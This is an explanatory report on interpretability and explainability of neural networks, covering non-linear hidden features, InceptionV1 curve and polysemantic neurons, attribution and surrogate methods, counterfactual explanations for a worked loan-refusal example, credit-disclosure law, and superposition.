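# Explaining meta-features: neural-network features with a highly non-linear relation to the raw inputs

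## What a meta-feature is and why it is hard to explain

A neural network is a program that turns raw inputs into an output through a long chain of simple arithmetic. Training on examples, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers in that chain. The raw inputs may be the brightness values of pixels, the words of a sentence or the entries in a bank's record of a customer. A meta-feature is an intermediate quantity that the network computes from the raw inputs through one or more non-linear steps and then uses as an input to later steps. In a photo classifier, it might measure how strongly a patch of the image contains a curved edge. In a credit model, it might combine income, debts and missed payments into a quantity that no column of the record contains.

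A common way to explain a network's answer is an attribution, which scores how much each raw input contributed. For a meta-feature, these scores can be accurate without telling the reader what the feature represents. *Interpretable Deep Learning in Drug Discovery* (2019) says this is difficult because hidden features depend on the inputs in an abstract, non-linear way. It also finds that networks trained on typical drug-development tasks learn features very similar to ones pharmaceutical researchers have used for decades, which gives some hope of explaining them.

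The word "meta-feature" has no settled meaning. *TreeView* (2016) used it for a summary of a network's hidden layer, a short list of cluster labels for each sample. In meta-learning, the study of how to choose and tune learning algorithms using experience from earlier tasks, it means a number that describes a whole dataset, such as its number of numerical columns. *Learning Abstract Task Representations* (Meskhi, Rivolli and colleagues, 2021) defines the extraction of these numbers as a function that takes in a dataset and returns a fixed count of values. This report is only about the quantity inside a network.

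### The arithmetic of a layer

Networks have layers, and each layer consists of neurons. A neuron is one hidden unit with its own incoming and outgoing weights. For a layer with inputs x, the whole computation is

h = σ(Wx + b)

W is a table of weights with one row per neuron, b is a list of constant offsets, and σ is a simple non-linear function that acts on each result separately. A common choice for σ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero: σ(q) = max(0, q). The number a neuron holds for a given input is its activation, and the same word covers the list h of all such numbers in a layer. The next layer takes h as its input and repeats the step with new weights:

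h₁ = σ(W₁x + b₁), h₂ = σ(W₂h₁ + b₂), h₃ = σ(W₃h₂ + b₃), and so on.

Language models also have components that move information between words, but every layer of a standard language model includes the same step. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on network internals, describes this design.

All the trouble comes from σ. Without it, two layers would collapse into one:

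W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂)

The right-hand side is a single weighted sum, as it would be with a hundred layers. Every input would have one fixed weight, and the list of those weights would be a complete explanation. With ReLU, a neuron whose sum falls below zero outputs zero. An input then affects the output only through the neurons that are on, and which neurons are on depends on all the inputs together. The output is therefore non-linear in the inputs, meaning that the effect of changing one input depends on the values of that input and of the others.

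The smallest example is the "exclusive or" (XOR) of two inputs, which equals 1 when exactly one of them is 1. *Not All Features Are Equal* (2019), a paper that grades features by the number of hidden layers they need, uses a toy problem of this kind, in which one input can go straight to the final stage while two others must first pass through a hidden layer that works out their XOR. Two ReLU neurons are enough:

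a = max(0, x₁ + x₂), c = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), f = a − 2c

The result f is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 when both are 0 or both are 1. Raising x₁ from 0 to 1 therefore adds 1 to f if x₂ is 0, and subtracts 1 if x₂ is 1. Averaged over the two cases, the effect of x₁ is zero. A ranking by average effect would put both inputs at the bottom, even though f depends only on them. A ranking by size of effect would correctly put both at the top, but it would not show that f means "one or the other but not both".

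### One pixel and its neighbours

Real meta-features pass through more steps. One well-studied example is a family of neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes how these neurons respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, each neuron at a different orientation. The network was trained to name what a photograph shows, without any instruction to detect curves.

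*An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes how the network builds curve detectors from pixels. Most neurons in the first layer respond to simple contrasts of colour or to edges. An edge neuron has positive weights on one side of a line and negative weights on the other, so its sum is large when one side is bright and the other dark. The second layer combines edge neurons of opposite polarity, so its neurons can respond to an edge whichever side is darker. The third layer combines short edge segments into lines and tiny curves, and larger curves appear in the fourth. The fifth layer contains the curve detectors proper. Their incoming weights are easy to interpret. They have an arc of positive weights from earlier curve detectors in a similar orientation, and negative weights from detectors in the opposing orientation.

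The effect of brightening one pixel just inside the arc depends on the pixels around it, so no score can report the pixel's importance independently of its neighbours. If the inside of the curve is already bright and the outside dark, the contrast grows and the curve neuron's activation rises. If the inside is dark and the outside bright, the change reduces the contrast and the activation falls. On a blank wall, the edge neurons may stay below zero, in which case nothing reaches the curve neuron. If the surrounding pixels form a curve that bends the opposite way, the extra brightness can strengthen a detector with a negative weight and lower the curve neuron's activation.

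*Curve Detectors*, a companion article in the same series, supports this with experiments on these neurons. It found that brightness, texture and colour had little effect on them, while simple drawings of curves could drive them as far as 24 standard deviations above their average activation. But barely perceptible changes in a drawn curve's orientation or bend could also shift the activation by several standard deviations. So "it detects curves" describes well what the neuron tracks across many images, but doesn't reliably predict how it will respond to a given small change in one image.

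### Two meanings of "non-linear"

"Non-linear" can describe how a feature depends on the inputs or how it is represented in a layer's activations. The term can be confusing because a feature may be non-linear in one sense but not the other. For example, a curve neuron's activation depends on the pixels in a highly non-linear way, but anyone with access to the network can read it as a single number.

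A direction is a weighted combination of a layer's activations, treated as a single quantity. A single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. In the XOR example, f = a − 2c is a direction in the hidden layer, with weights 1 and −2. It is linear in a and c but non-linear in x₁ and x₂. XOR is non-linearly represented in the raw inputs, meaning that no single weighted sum of them, with or without a constant, can separate the cases where XOR is 1 from those where it is 0. For any such sum, the values at (0,0) and (1,1) add up to the same total as the values at (1,0) and (0,1), so the values in one pair can't both be lower than the values in the other. In the hidden layer, XOR is linearly represented. Much of what hidden layers do is this kind of conversion.

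How far large networks store concepts as directions is an empirical question. The idea that they do is called the "linear representation hypothesis". Its strong form covers all concepts, and its weak form covers only some. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that networks could use highly non-linear representations but tend towards strikingly linear ones, though researchers have shown the strong form to be false for some models. Barez and colleagues likewise treat the hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings, and the weak form seems safe to assume.

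Directions also matter because a feature may not have its own neuron. For example, the curve neurons in InceptionV1 do not cover every orientation. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) found features for some of the missing orientations with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. One possible reason that such features lack their own neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by letting the features overlap.

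A linear layout makes a meta-feature easy to measure and to manipulate. It does nothing to tell a reader what the feature is about.

### Three questions about one feature

An explanation of a meta-feature may describe what activates it, how the network computes it, or what later layers use it for. Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that curve detectors really detect curves. Four concern what activates the neurons: images optimised to excite them, photographs that excite them, artificial curves, and photographs rotated step by step until one neuron stops responding and the next starts. Two concern the computation. The team read a curve-detecting procedure off the weights, then set weights by hand to reproduce it. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, report that the hand-made neurons approximate the learned ones across a range of radii and orientations. The last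 argument concerns use, since neurons that respond to circles and spirals take the curve detectors as inputs.

The three answers agree for curves, which is partly why curves are an easy example, but they can differ for other features. In its fourth layer, InceptionV1 combines line detectors into neurons that respond to triangles. According to *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*, later layers often seem to use these neurons merely as a sign that several edges are present, or together with many other neurons to find the outline of a convex object. The name "triangle detector" describes what activates these neurons but is misleading about how they are used. Other neurons respond to a coarse pattern on one side and a fine pattern on the other, which makes sense only once one knows that this contrast helps to find the border of an object against an out-of-focus background.

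*Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) adds that some features may concern the output or a hidden stage of the computation, and compares those about the output to motor signals in an animal's brain, such as "open mouth". Attribution to raw inputs would give little more than a list of the inputs that precede such a signal, which is a roundabout way to describe it.

### Readable, faithful, or both

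What counts as an explanation depends on who has to understand it. A non-specialist here is a person without machine-learning training, who may well be an expert in another field. A refused loan applicant needs to know what to contest. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) cites the European Union's data-protection law, which gives people a right to challenge certain automated decisions. Doctors have to judge whether a diagnosis rests on signs they would accept. An auditor checks a system on behalf of others and wants to know whether it relies on something it should not. A chess grandmaster wants to learn any ideas the network has found that no player has yet named.

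Zhang and colleagues define interpretability as the ability to give explanations in terms a human understands. They hold that these terms should come from knowledge of the task, such as parts and textures instead of pixels, or recurring motifs instead of a raw genetic sequence. That seems right for all these readers. But their survey also counts the Linux operating system's source code as interpretable, however overwhelming it may be. That definition is too broad for a patient or a loan applicant.

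An explanation should be faithful as well as understandable. Faithfulness is how well it matches what the network computes. A complete printout of the weights is entirely faithful, but nobody can understand it. An explanation that is easy to understand but wrong is more dangerous because it looks like success. For example, many of the photographs that most strongly activate one curve neuron in InceptionV1 show clocks, so a reader could easily accept the false explanation that the neuron detects clocks. The same problem occurs in language models. Sharkey and colleagues describe work by Bolukbasi and colleagues on BERT in which people read dramatically different meanings into the same direction, depending on which dataset the example texts came from. People can find a theme in a handful of examples even when the direction was picked arbitrarily.

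Descriptions of features therefore need to be tested. In one test, a person or a language model uses only the description to predict how strongly the feature will respond to new inputs, and a researcher compares the predictions with the real activations. A looser test is detection, in which the reader only has to pick out which new inputs contain the thing described. Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Curve Detectors*, did something close to this when he sorted over 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and opposing curves without seeing the activations. His labels matched different levels of activation well. Weighted by how much each level contributes to the neuron's average output, curves and imperfect curves made up 55%. *Curve Detectors* attributes the rest to labelling errors and noise, and some of the supposed misses did turn out to contain faint curves. Still,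 45% is a lot to attribute to error and noise, and Cammarata was hardly a neutral judge of his own article's claim.

Both of these tests check what activates a feature, so a description of something that merely tends to accompany the real cause can pass them. An intervention changes an activation to see what changes downstream. A researcher might run a language model on "the capital of France is", replace some activations with those from "the capital of Italy is", and check whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome. Adding a direction to the activations to change a model's behaviour is called steering. Interventions provide causal evidence, which the other tests cannot, but this evidence also has limits. Barez and colleagues point out that a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests need not be the model's only or complete representation of refusal.

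The remaining test measures what a person can do after the explanation that they could not do before, such as spot a wrong diagnosis or find a better chess move. This test matters most for non-specialists, and it needs a fair comparison with simpler aids, which Sharkey and colleagues find uncommon in the field. Because it measures usefulness rather than truth, an explanation can pass the test and still be false of the network. A doctor may do better with a false explanation simply because it prompts a second look at the scan.

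## A refused loan: scoring the inputs and replacing the network with rules

Consider an invented lender whose network takes in two facts about each application. The first, x₁, is 1 if the applicant's income is seasonal and 0 if it arrives evenly through the year. The second, x₂, is 1 if the repayments are seasonal and 0 if they are the same every month. All four combinations are equally common. The hidden layer has two ReLU neurons, and the next step adds them up:

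m = max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂ − x₁)

A higher m means a higher estimated risk, and the lender refuses anyone with m = 1. A farmer who earns everything at harvest but must repay monthly has m = 1, because money is due in months when none comes in. A teacher on a steady salary who must repay one large sum every autumn also has m = 1. A farmer who repays after harvest has m = 0, as does a teacher who repays monthly. In all four cases, the meta-feature m measures whether there is a mismatch between the timing of the repayments and the timing of the income. This is again the XOR function, computed by different neurons.

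### Scoring the two inputs

The simplest attribution fits a weighted sum, w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, to the network's outputs and treats the weights as scores. The two inputs are uncorrelated here, so least squares gives each weight separately. Both x₁ and m equal 1 in only one row out of four, and each has an average of ½, so

w₁ = cov(x₁, m) / var(x₁) = (¼ − ½ × ½) / ¼ = 0

By symmetry w₂ is also zero, and w₀ is ½. The fitted sum gives every applicant a mismatch of ½, which is wrong for all of them.

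A gradient is the rate at which the output changes as one input rises slightly, so using it here requires allowing incomes and repayments to be partly seasonal. For the refused farmer at (1, 0), the gradient is +1 for income and −1 for repayments. This is correct, since either less seasonal income or more seasonal repayments would lower the risk. For the farmer at (1, 1), no gradient exists because the function has a crease there, and a small change in either input alone raises m. Software usually reports zero for both inputs, which wrongly suggests that neither matters.

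Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. In an attribution, the inputs are the team. Let v(S) be the average output when the inputs in the set S keep the applicant's values and the others vary as they do among all applicants. The score for x₁ is the average of what it adds when it joins first and what it adds when it joins second:

φ₁ = ½ [v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½ [v({1, 2}) − v({2})]

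With nothing fixed, the average mismatch is ½. Fixing one input leaves it at ½, because the other input is still equally likely to match or not. Fixing both gives m. So φ₁ = φ₂ = ½ (m − ½).

| Applicant | x₁ | x₂ | m | Shapley value of x₁ | Shapley value of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, monthly repayments | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Teacher, seasonal repayments | 0 | 1 | 1 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
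| Farmer, monthly repayments | 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Farmer, seasonal repayments | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

Both farmers have x₁ = 1, yet it scores +0.25 for one and −0.25 for the other. The arithmetic is correct, because each applicant's two scores add up to the gap between that applicant's mismatch and the average. But if the refused farmer learns that seasonal income counted against her and in her neighbour's favour, she will reasonably conclude that the lender is being arbitrary.

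An interaction score does better. It measures how far the effect of one input depends on another:

m(1, 1) − m(1, 0) − m(0, 1) + m(0, 0) = 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2

As with XOR, changing one input switches the effect of the other from +1 to −1, a difference of −2. On the four rows, m equals x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, and with some effort a reader could work out from this formula that m means "mismatch". But the number of scores grows quickly with the number of inputs. Twenty inputs have 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, and a meta-feature several layers deep may depend on even larger groups.

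### What attribution scores cannot settle

The refused farmer probably wants to know what to change. Her Shapley values don't tell her this, because both inputs score +0.25 even though one would have to fall and the other to rise. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem is general. Its main theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output for this applicant and the average output over a baseline, such as the training data. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of single inputs, each input's score depends only on its own function. Shapley values have both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the applicant.

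Suppose someone uses such a score to decide whether raising one input would raise or lower the output. Call the chance of recognising a rising model the specificity, and the chance of recognising a falling one the sensitivity, each taken for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 for both, and no way of reading the scores is guaranteed to do better. The proof uses the fact that the baseline makes part of each score depend on the model's outputs for people quite unlike the applicant. Changing those outputs can give the score any value, even if the model stays the same near the applicant. Every possible score can therefore come from either a rising model or a falling one, and ReLU networks of moderate size can represent both.

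A lender could reply that its own network is not the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on eight standard datasets, including one on credit approval, and trained ten networks for each. They moved one input at a time by up to a tenth of its range and checked whether the scores predicted if the network's output would rise or fall. In almost all the experiments, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing. Plain gradients and LIME, a method that fits a weighted sum to the model's outputs near one case, did much better on some of the tabular datasets. On images, no method beat guessing by much. These results from small networks and standard datasets may not carry over to a large lender's model, but they make the lender's reply hard to accept without evidence.

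The theorem doesn't rule out every approach. If the model is a weighted sum, all these methods recover it. Gradients are reliable for sufficiently small changes, and extra knowledge about the model or the data may also help. The theorem also assumes that inputs have a continuous range, or at least more than a few possible values, so the loan example, with its two yes-or-no facts, illustrates the problem but falls outside the theorem. Another option is to query the model many times. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 queries would detect, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms, whether a group of ten inputs matters, provided that the output can't change too abruptly. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs, but the mismatch network has only two yes-or-no inputs, so four queries cover every case.

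Correlated inputs cause a separate problem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that no ranking of such inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof assumes little more than that some equally good models rank the inputs differently. If a bank records both monthly and annual income, retraining might swap their places in the ranking without changing the network's accuracy.

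### Trees, rules and formulas

Another approach is to replace the network with a model people can read, called a surrogate model, and explain that instead. Researchers usually judge a surrogate by its fidelity, the share of cases in which it gives the same answer as the network.

The surrogate in *TreeView* is a decision tree, a sequence of simple questions that ends in an answer. Its questions concern hidden activations, not raw inputs. The method works in four steps:

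1. It sorts a layer's neurons into groups, called factors, whose activations are distributed similarly across the training data.
2. Within each factor, it sorts the training examples into clusters. Every example now has one cluster label per factor.
3. For each factor, a random forest (many decision trees that vote) learns to predict the cluster label from the raw inputs. The analyst can see which inputs the forest relied on most.
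4. A single decision tree learns to predict the network's task from the cluster labels.

*TreeView* demonstrates this on 2,310 small image regions from seven outdoor categories. For one region, the first factor ruled out grass, path, sky and window, and it took three more factors to rule out cement. For another region, which was misclassified, the factors failed to separate foliage from window, the correct answer. An engineer can use this to see where the classification went wrong.

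The reported accuracies are 96% and 94%, presumably for the network and the surrogate respectively, but fidelity is not reported. If both accuracies come from the same test images, the two models agree on between 90% and 98% of them. On the loan network, the method could group applicants by whether the first neuron, the second or neither was on, and a tree would then refuse the first two groups. This finds the right distinction, but the method links the groups back to the raw inputs by ranking those inputs, and by symmetry income and repayments would rank equally. A person would still have to supply the label "mismatch".

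Naming is easier if someone groups the inputs first. Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2021) did this in *Metafeatures-Based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data* for models with thousands of sparse inputs, such as the Facebook pages a person has liked. Their "metafeatures" are groups of related inputs, derived from the data rather than from inside a network. They explained logistic regressions and random forests, but the procedure could also be applied to a network because it needs only the model's outputs.

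Either experts or an algorithm can group the pages, for example under "fashion" or "food" if experts do it. The algorithm approximates the large table of people and pages by the product of two smaller tables, one linking people to groups and the other linking groups to pages. It then assigns each page to its strongest group. A person's value for a group is the share of their likes that fall in it. A decision tree with at most five levels learns to reproduce the model's answers from these shares, which gives at most 32 rules. One rule predicts that a user is a woman if more than 2% of the user's likes concern fashion and more than 2% concern food.

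Ramon and colleagues compared these rules with rules on the original inputs across nine datasets. For the logistic regressions, the algorithm's groups gave higher fidelity than the original inputs on eight datasets, and the average gain over all nine was 6.05 percentage points. On the Facebook data, fidelity was 75.08% with the original inputs, 77.66% with the experts' groups and 81.73% with the algorithm's groups. On a set of film-viewing records, the experts' groups gave lower fidelity than the original inputs. The researchers did not test whether people understood any of the rules.

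Fidelity figures need to be compared with the score from always guessing the most common answer. For a set of news posts, the rules on grouped words agreed with the model 96.11% of the time, but only about 4% of the posts were about the topic, atheism, so a rule that always answered "no" would have scored almost the same. For predicting which Flickr photographs were popular, rules on the original inputs had a fidelity of 63.23%, about the same as always answering "unpopular", since about 63% of the photographs were unpopular. Rules on grouped inputs reached 83.69%, a real improvement.

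The loan example shows how a surrogate with high fidelity can still mislead. Suppose that 95% of applicants now have monthly repayments, and the surrogate is the single rule "refuse if income is seasonal". The rule matches the network for everyone with monthly repayments and gives the opposite answer for everyone with seasonal ones, so its fidelity is 95%. It is wrong about every farmer who repays after harvest, and the reason it gives is for a decision the lender did not make. Even when the rule and the network agree, the rule's reason may be wrong. For the refused farmer, it leaves out the fact that a different repayment schedule would have got her the loan.

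Rules can also change with the data they come from. Ramon and colleagues extracted them repeatedly from resampled versions of each dataset and measured how many groups any two sets of rules had in common. On the Facebook data, the average overlap was 18.81%, compared with 50.44% when the rules used the experts' fixed groups.

Their rules did expose a fault that would matter to an auditor. In the atheism model, one group consisted of words from the name and signature of a single contributor, who had written 7.29% of the posts on that topic. The model had partly learned to recognise him. The rules on individual words made this much harder to see.

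A formula is a third kind of substitute, and it can express how inputs combine. Alaa and van der Schaar (2019), in *Demystifying Black-box Models with Symbolic Metamodels*, search for one automatically. Their method queries the model at random points and looks for a formula g that minimises the average squared difference from the model's output f. To avoid choosing the form in advance, they build g from Meijer G-functions, a general family whose members become familiar functions, such as exponentials, logarithms, polynomials and cosines, when a few parameters are set to the right values. The formula g is a sum of these functions, with one for each input and one for each product of two inputs to capture interactions. The method adjusts the parameters step by step to reduce the error. If the resulting formula is not of a kind the user allows, the method looks for a nearby one that is, or uses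 a polynomial instead.

On four known functions of one input, closed-form formulas scored an R² of 0.999, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Polynomials scored between 0.985 and 0.999 on three of the functions but −4.75 on the fourth, an oscillating curve. None of these tests involved a trained network. Alaa and van der Schaar did fit formulas to networks trained on XOR and two other artificial tasks, but they measured whether the formula ranked the relevant inputs highly, not how closely it matched the network. In a medical example, they used a formula to replace a model of breast-cancer mortality made of boosted decision trees. The accuracy figure of 0.833, compared with 0.762 for a calculator in current use, is for the original model, not the formula.

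A formula's measured fit depends on which inputs are used to test it. The formula x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ reproduces the loan network exactly for all four possible applicants, but its R² over the whole square of values between 0 and 1 is only 0.2. At (½, ½), for example, the formula gives ½ and the network gives 0. Scoring the formula on random points like those in Alaa and van der Schaar's procedure would make it look poor because of inputs that no applicant can have. Conversely, a good average fit over the square could hide a bad fit for the few combinations that occur in practice.

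A lender should first check whether it needs the network at all. On data from a dating site, Ramon and colleagues found that a small set of rules predicted the true answers better than the logistic regression the rules were supposed to explain (94.38% versus 82.71%). In such a case, the lender can replace the complicated model with the rules, which then explain every decision because they make it.

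### Had the repayments been seasonal

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the inputs that would have changed the decision. The refused farmer has two of these:

- Had your income been spread evenly over the year, we would have approved the loan.
- Had your repayments been seasonal, we would have approved the loan.

Both are true of the network, and the lender can check them by running it again with one value changed, without a baseline or surrogate. The applicant can also act on the second by asking for a different schedule. This is the best explanation so far for her purpose, and it doesn't name the meta-feature.

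A counterfactual explanation covers a single case. From the first statement alone, the applicant may conclude that seasonal income is always bad, but her neighbour's approved loan shows that it isn't. With both statements, she has a good chance of working out the principle. But a real application with dozens of inputs has many possible counterfactuals, and someone has to choose which to show. The usual criterion is the smallest change, which is hard to define when one change is a new job and the other is a new payment date. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) reports a pilot study in which the standard measures of a good counterfactual matched people's preferences poorly. Participants often disagreed with fixed weights for how hard each input is to change, which suggests asking the applicant how hard each change would be.

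A related form of explanation uses "even if" instead of "had", as in "even if you had asked for a smaller sum, we would still have refused." *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026) tested whether people prefer such statements when they also mention a second, supporting feature. Across 32 loan scenarios, participants judged the fuller version more useful 80% of the time for refusals and 69% for approvals. This is encouraging for explaining refusals that depend on a combination of features, although the study measured people's preferences, not their understanding.

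### What a lender must tell the applicant

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender to give reasons when it refuses credit. Regulation B sets out the details, including the "adverse action notice" that carries the reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) dealt with complex algorithms generally, and *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) applied the requirement to artificial intelligence. Under the later circular, lenders may not simply tick items on the Bureau's sample form if those items are not the accurate and specific reasons for the decision.

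In May 2025, the Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents, including the 2022 circular. It did not dispute their content in its notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). The National Consumer Law Center's online library marks the 2022 circular as withdrawn but has no such mark at the start of its entry for the 2023 circular, which suggests but does not confirm that the later one has not been withdrawn. Either way, the duty itself comes from the Act and the regulation. A major revision of Regulation B took effect on 21 July 2026, according to Mondaq's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement*. The National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* lists core changes on discrimination, the discouragement of applicants and special credit programmes, but none on notices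 of refusal.

So a lender in late 2026 must still give the farmer specific and accurate reasons. Regulation B's official commentary has long allowed lenders to name a factor without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant. A notice listing only "seasonal income" might therefore comply, but she would learn very little from it. "Repayment schedule does not fit income pattern" would still be short and much more accurate.

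Colorado goes further on data. From 1 January 2027, banks there will have to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data it used to refuse a loan, and let them correct mistakes (Crosman, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, 2026). The state's rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection (PYMNTS, *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, 2026). The right to correct mistakes would help an applicant whose income the bank had recorded wrongly. The farmer, though, would see two correct entries, and neither would show that their combination was the problem.

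In the European Union, Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions based on certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The lender has to provide the explanation on request, but the article does not require it to disclose the model or use any particular method. A sentence about mismatch would seem to meet the standard better than a table of scores. An amending law in force since July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest, and it is unclear whether an applicant could rely on Article 86 before then.

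### Whether the reasons help

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, asked 288 people online to accept or reject loan requests. Most had little experience of the task. They practised on eight requests with feedback, then judged another eight without it, earning a small bonus for each correct answer. One group worked alone, and another saw only the AI's prediction, its confidence and its general accuracy. Four other groups also saw an explanation: similar past cases, scores for the inputs, rules or counterfactuals.

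In the planned test, neither input scores nor counterfactuals produced a gain in accuracy that met the study's strict threshold for significance. Counterfactuals appeared to improve accuracy in a later exploratory analysis, but this still needs to be confirmed, because Cau and Spano ran several such analyses after seeing the main results. There were also signs that counterfactuals could confuse people when the AI was right, and participants found them harder to understand than input scores. The AI's stated confidence had a clearer effect. High confidence more than tripled the odds that a participant followed the AI.

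All these participants played the lender, whereas a refused applicant has to decide whether to dispute the data, change something and reapply, or go elsewhere. People in the two studies of applicants' explanations above were asked which statement they found more useful or would be more willing to act on, and neither result shows that anyone then made a better decision. The comments from Cau and Spano's participants are still suggestive, since ten of the roughly 48 people who saw input scores said they wanted to know why each attribute had received its weight.

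## An image neuron that responds to cats and cars

The loan example had only four kinds of applicant, so we could list them all and see that every refusal involved a mismatch. There are too many possible photographs to do the same for a neuron in an image network. Researchers instead look at a small selection of pictures the neuron responds to and try to work out what they have in common.

The most disputed case is a neuron in InceptionV1, the classifier with the curve detectors. It is labeled 4e:55 because it is number 55 in layer 4e, the tenth of twelve layers. It responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. In 2020, researchers presented it as having several unrelated meanings. In October 2026, one of them, Nick Cammarata, announced that cats and cars did have something in common.

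### Two ways to picture a neuron

Feature visualisation produces an artificial image that activates a chosen neuron strongly. It starts with random noise and repeats one step many times:

x ← x + η · ∂a(x)/∂x

Here x is the image, a(x) is the neuron's activation, and η is a small number that sets the step size. The last term is the gradient of the activation with respect to the pixels. Each step changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation. The network's weights stay fixed.

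On its own, this procedure tends to produce a fine speckle that activates the neuron but doesn't look like anything recognizable. Researchers therefore discourage very fine detail, and they shift, rotate and resize the image slightly between steps so that only fairly robust patterns survive. The result is often a strange collage, such as several eyes in one patch of fur. *Curve Detectors* warns newcomers that reading these images takes some skill. *conv2d0 · Channel 0*, a page in an online viewer for InceptionV1, calls such an image a "visual hypothesis" about the neuron, which seems to express the right level of confidence.

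The other method is to run many photographs through the network, sort them by the neuron's activation and display the top few in a grid. These are at least real photographs of the kind the network was built for. But ten pictures out of the roughly 1.3 million in ImageNet's training set show little about what activates the neuron moderately, and they may share something irrelevant, like the clocks that activated a curve detector.

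### Cat faces, cat legs and car fronts

Olah and colleagues used both methods in *Zoom In* and concluded that 4e:55 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They rejected the idea that these share some subtle feature, because the artificial images contained eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, which looked like separate things. They called such a neuron polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several things that an observer sees as unrelated.

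Polysemantic neurons make a network much harder to explain. Suppose a later neuron has a large positive weight from 4e:55. If 4e:55 detected only cats, this weight would suggest that the later neuron uses evidence of cats. But 4e:55 also detects cars, so we can't tell from the weight alone which of the two matters. The uncertainty grows with every polysemantic neuron in the chain of connections.

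The earlier article *Feature Visualization* (2017) gave a less pessimistic account of layer 4e. It noted in its appendix that many neurons there react to multiple concepts, but that these are usually still visually similar. It did mention neurons in the previous layer that react to unrelated concepts, and it recommended checking them against varied artificial images and real photographs.

### Five features in two neurons

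*Zoom In* offered superposition as an explanation for polysemantic neurons. In its example, one neuron detected cars from their windows and wheels, but in the next layer the car feature seemed to spread across several neurons that mainly responded to dogs. Olah and colleagues suggested that the network did this to save space. Cars and dogs seldom appear in the same part of a photograph, so the same neurons could represent both, and later layers could tell them apart by combining several neurons.

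Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that training can produce this kind of packing. They trained tiny networks to compress a list of features into a smaller number of hidden units and then recover the whole list. With five features and two units, the number of features the network kept depended on how often they occurred. When all five were always present, it kept only the two most important. When each was absent 80% of the time, it kept four. At 90%, it kept all five and arranged them like the corners of a pentagon.

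The pentagon is easy to check by hand. In this version, the features have invented names, and each is either absent (0) or present (1). Each present feature adds its first weight to unit A and its second to unit B. These units have no ReLU, so their activations can be negative.

| Feature | Weight on A | Weight on B |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Car | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Boat | −0.81 | 0.59 |
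| Clock | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| Tree | 0.31 | −0.95 |

To recover a feature, the next step multiplies A and B by that feature's weights, adds the two results, subtracts 0.31 and applies a ReLU. The subtraction removes the overlap between neighbouring corners of the pentagon.

| In the picture | A | B | Features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1.00 | 0.00 | Cat 0.69 |
| Cat and car | 1.31 | 0.95 | Cat 1.00, car 1.00 |
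| Cat and boat | 0.19 | 0.59 | Car 0.31 |

A cat alone comes through somewhat weakened, and a cat with a car comes through perfectly. A cat with a boat comes out as a faint car, with no trace of the cat or the boat. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* warns lay readers of the same kind of confusion, where "dog" and "heart" together might register as "apple".

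Such errors matter less when features are rare. If each of the five appears independently in one picture in ten, two or more appear together in about 8% of pictures. If each appears in one picture in a hundred, this falls to about 0.1%, and the network can represent three extra features with very few errors. Someone who examined only unit A would find that its activation rises for cats, cars and trees, and might look for something they have in common without finding it. The grouping comes from the geometry, and another arrangement would have worked equally well.

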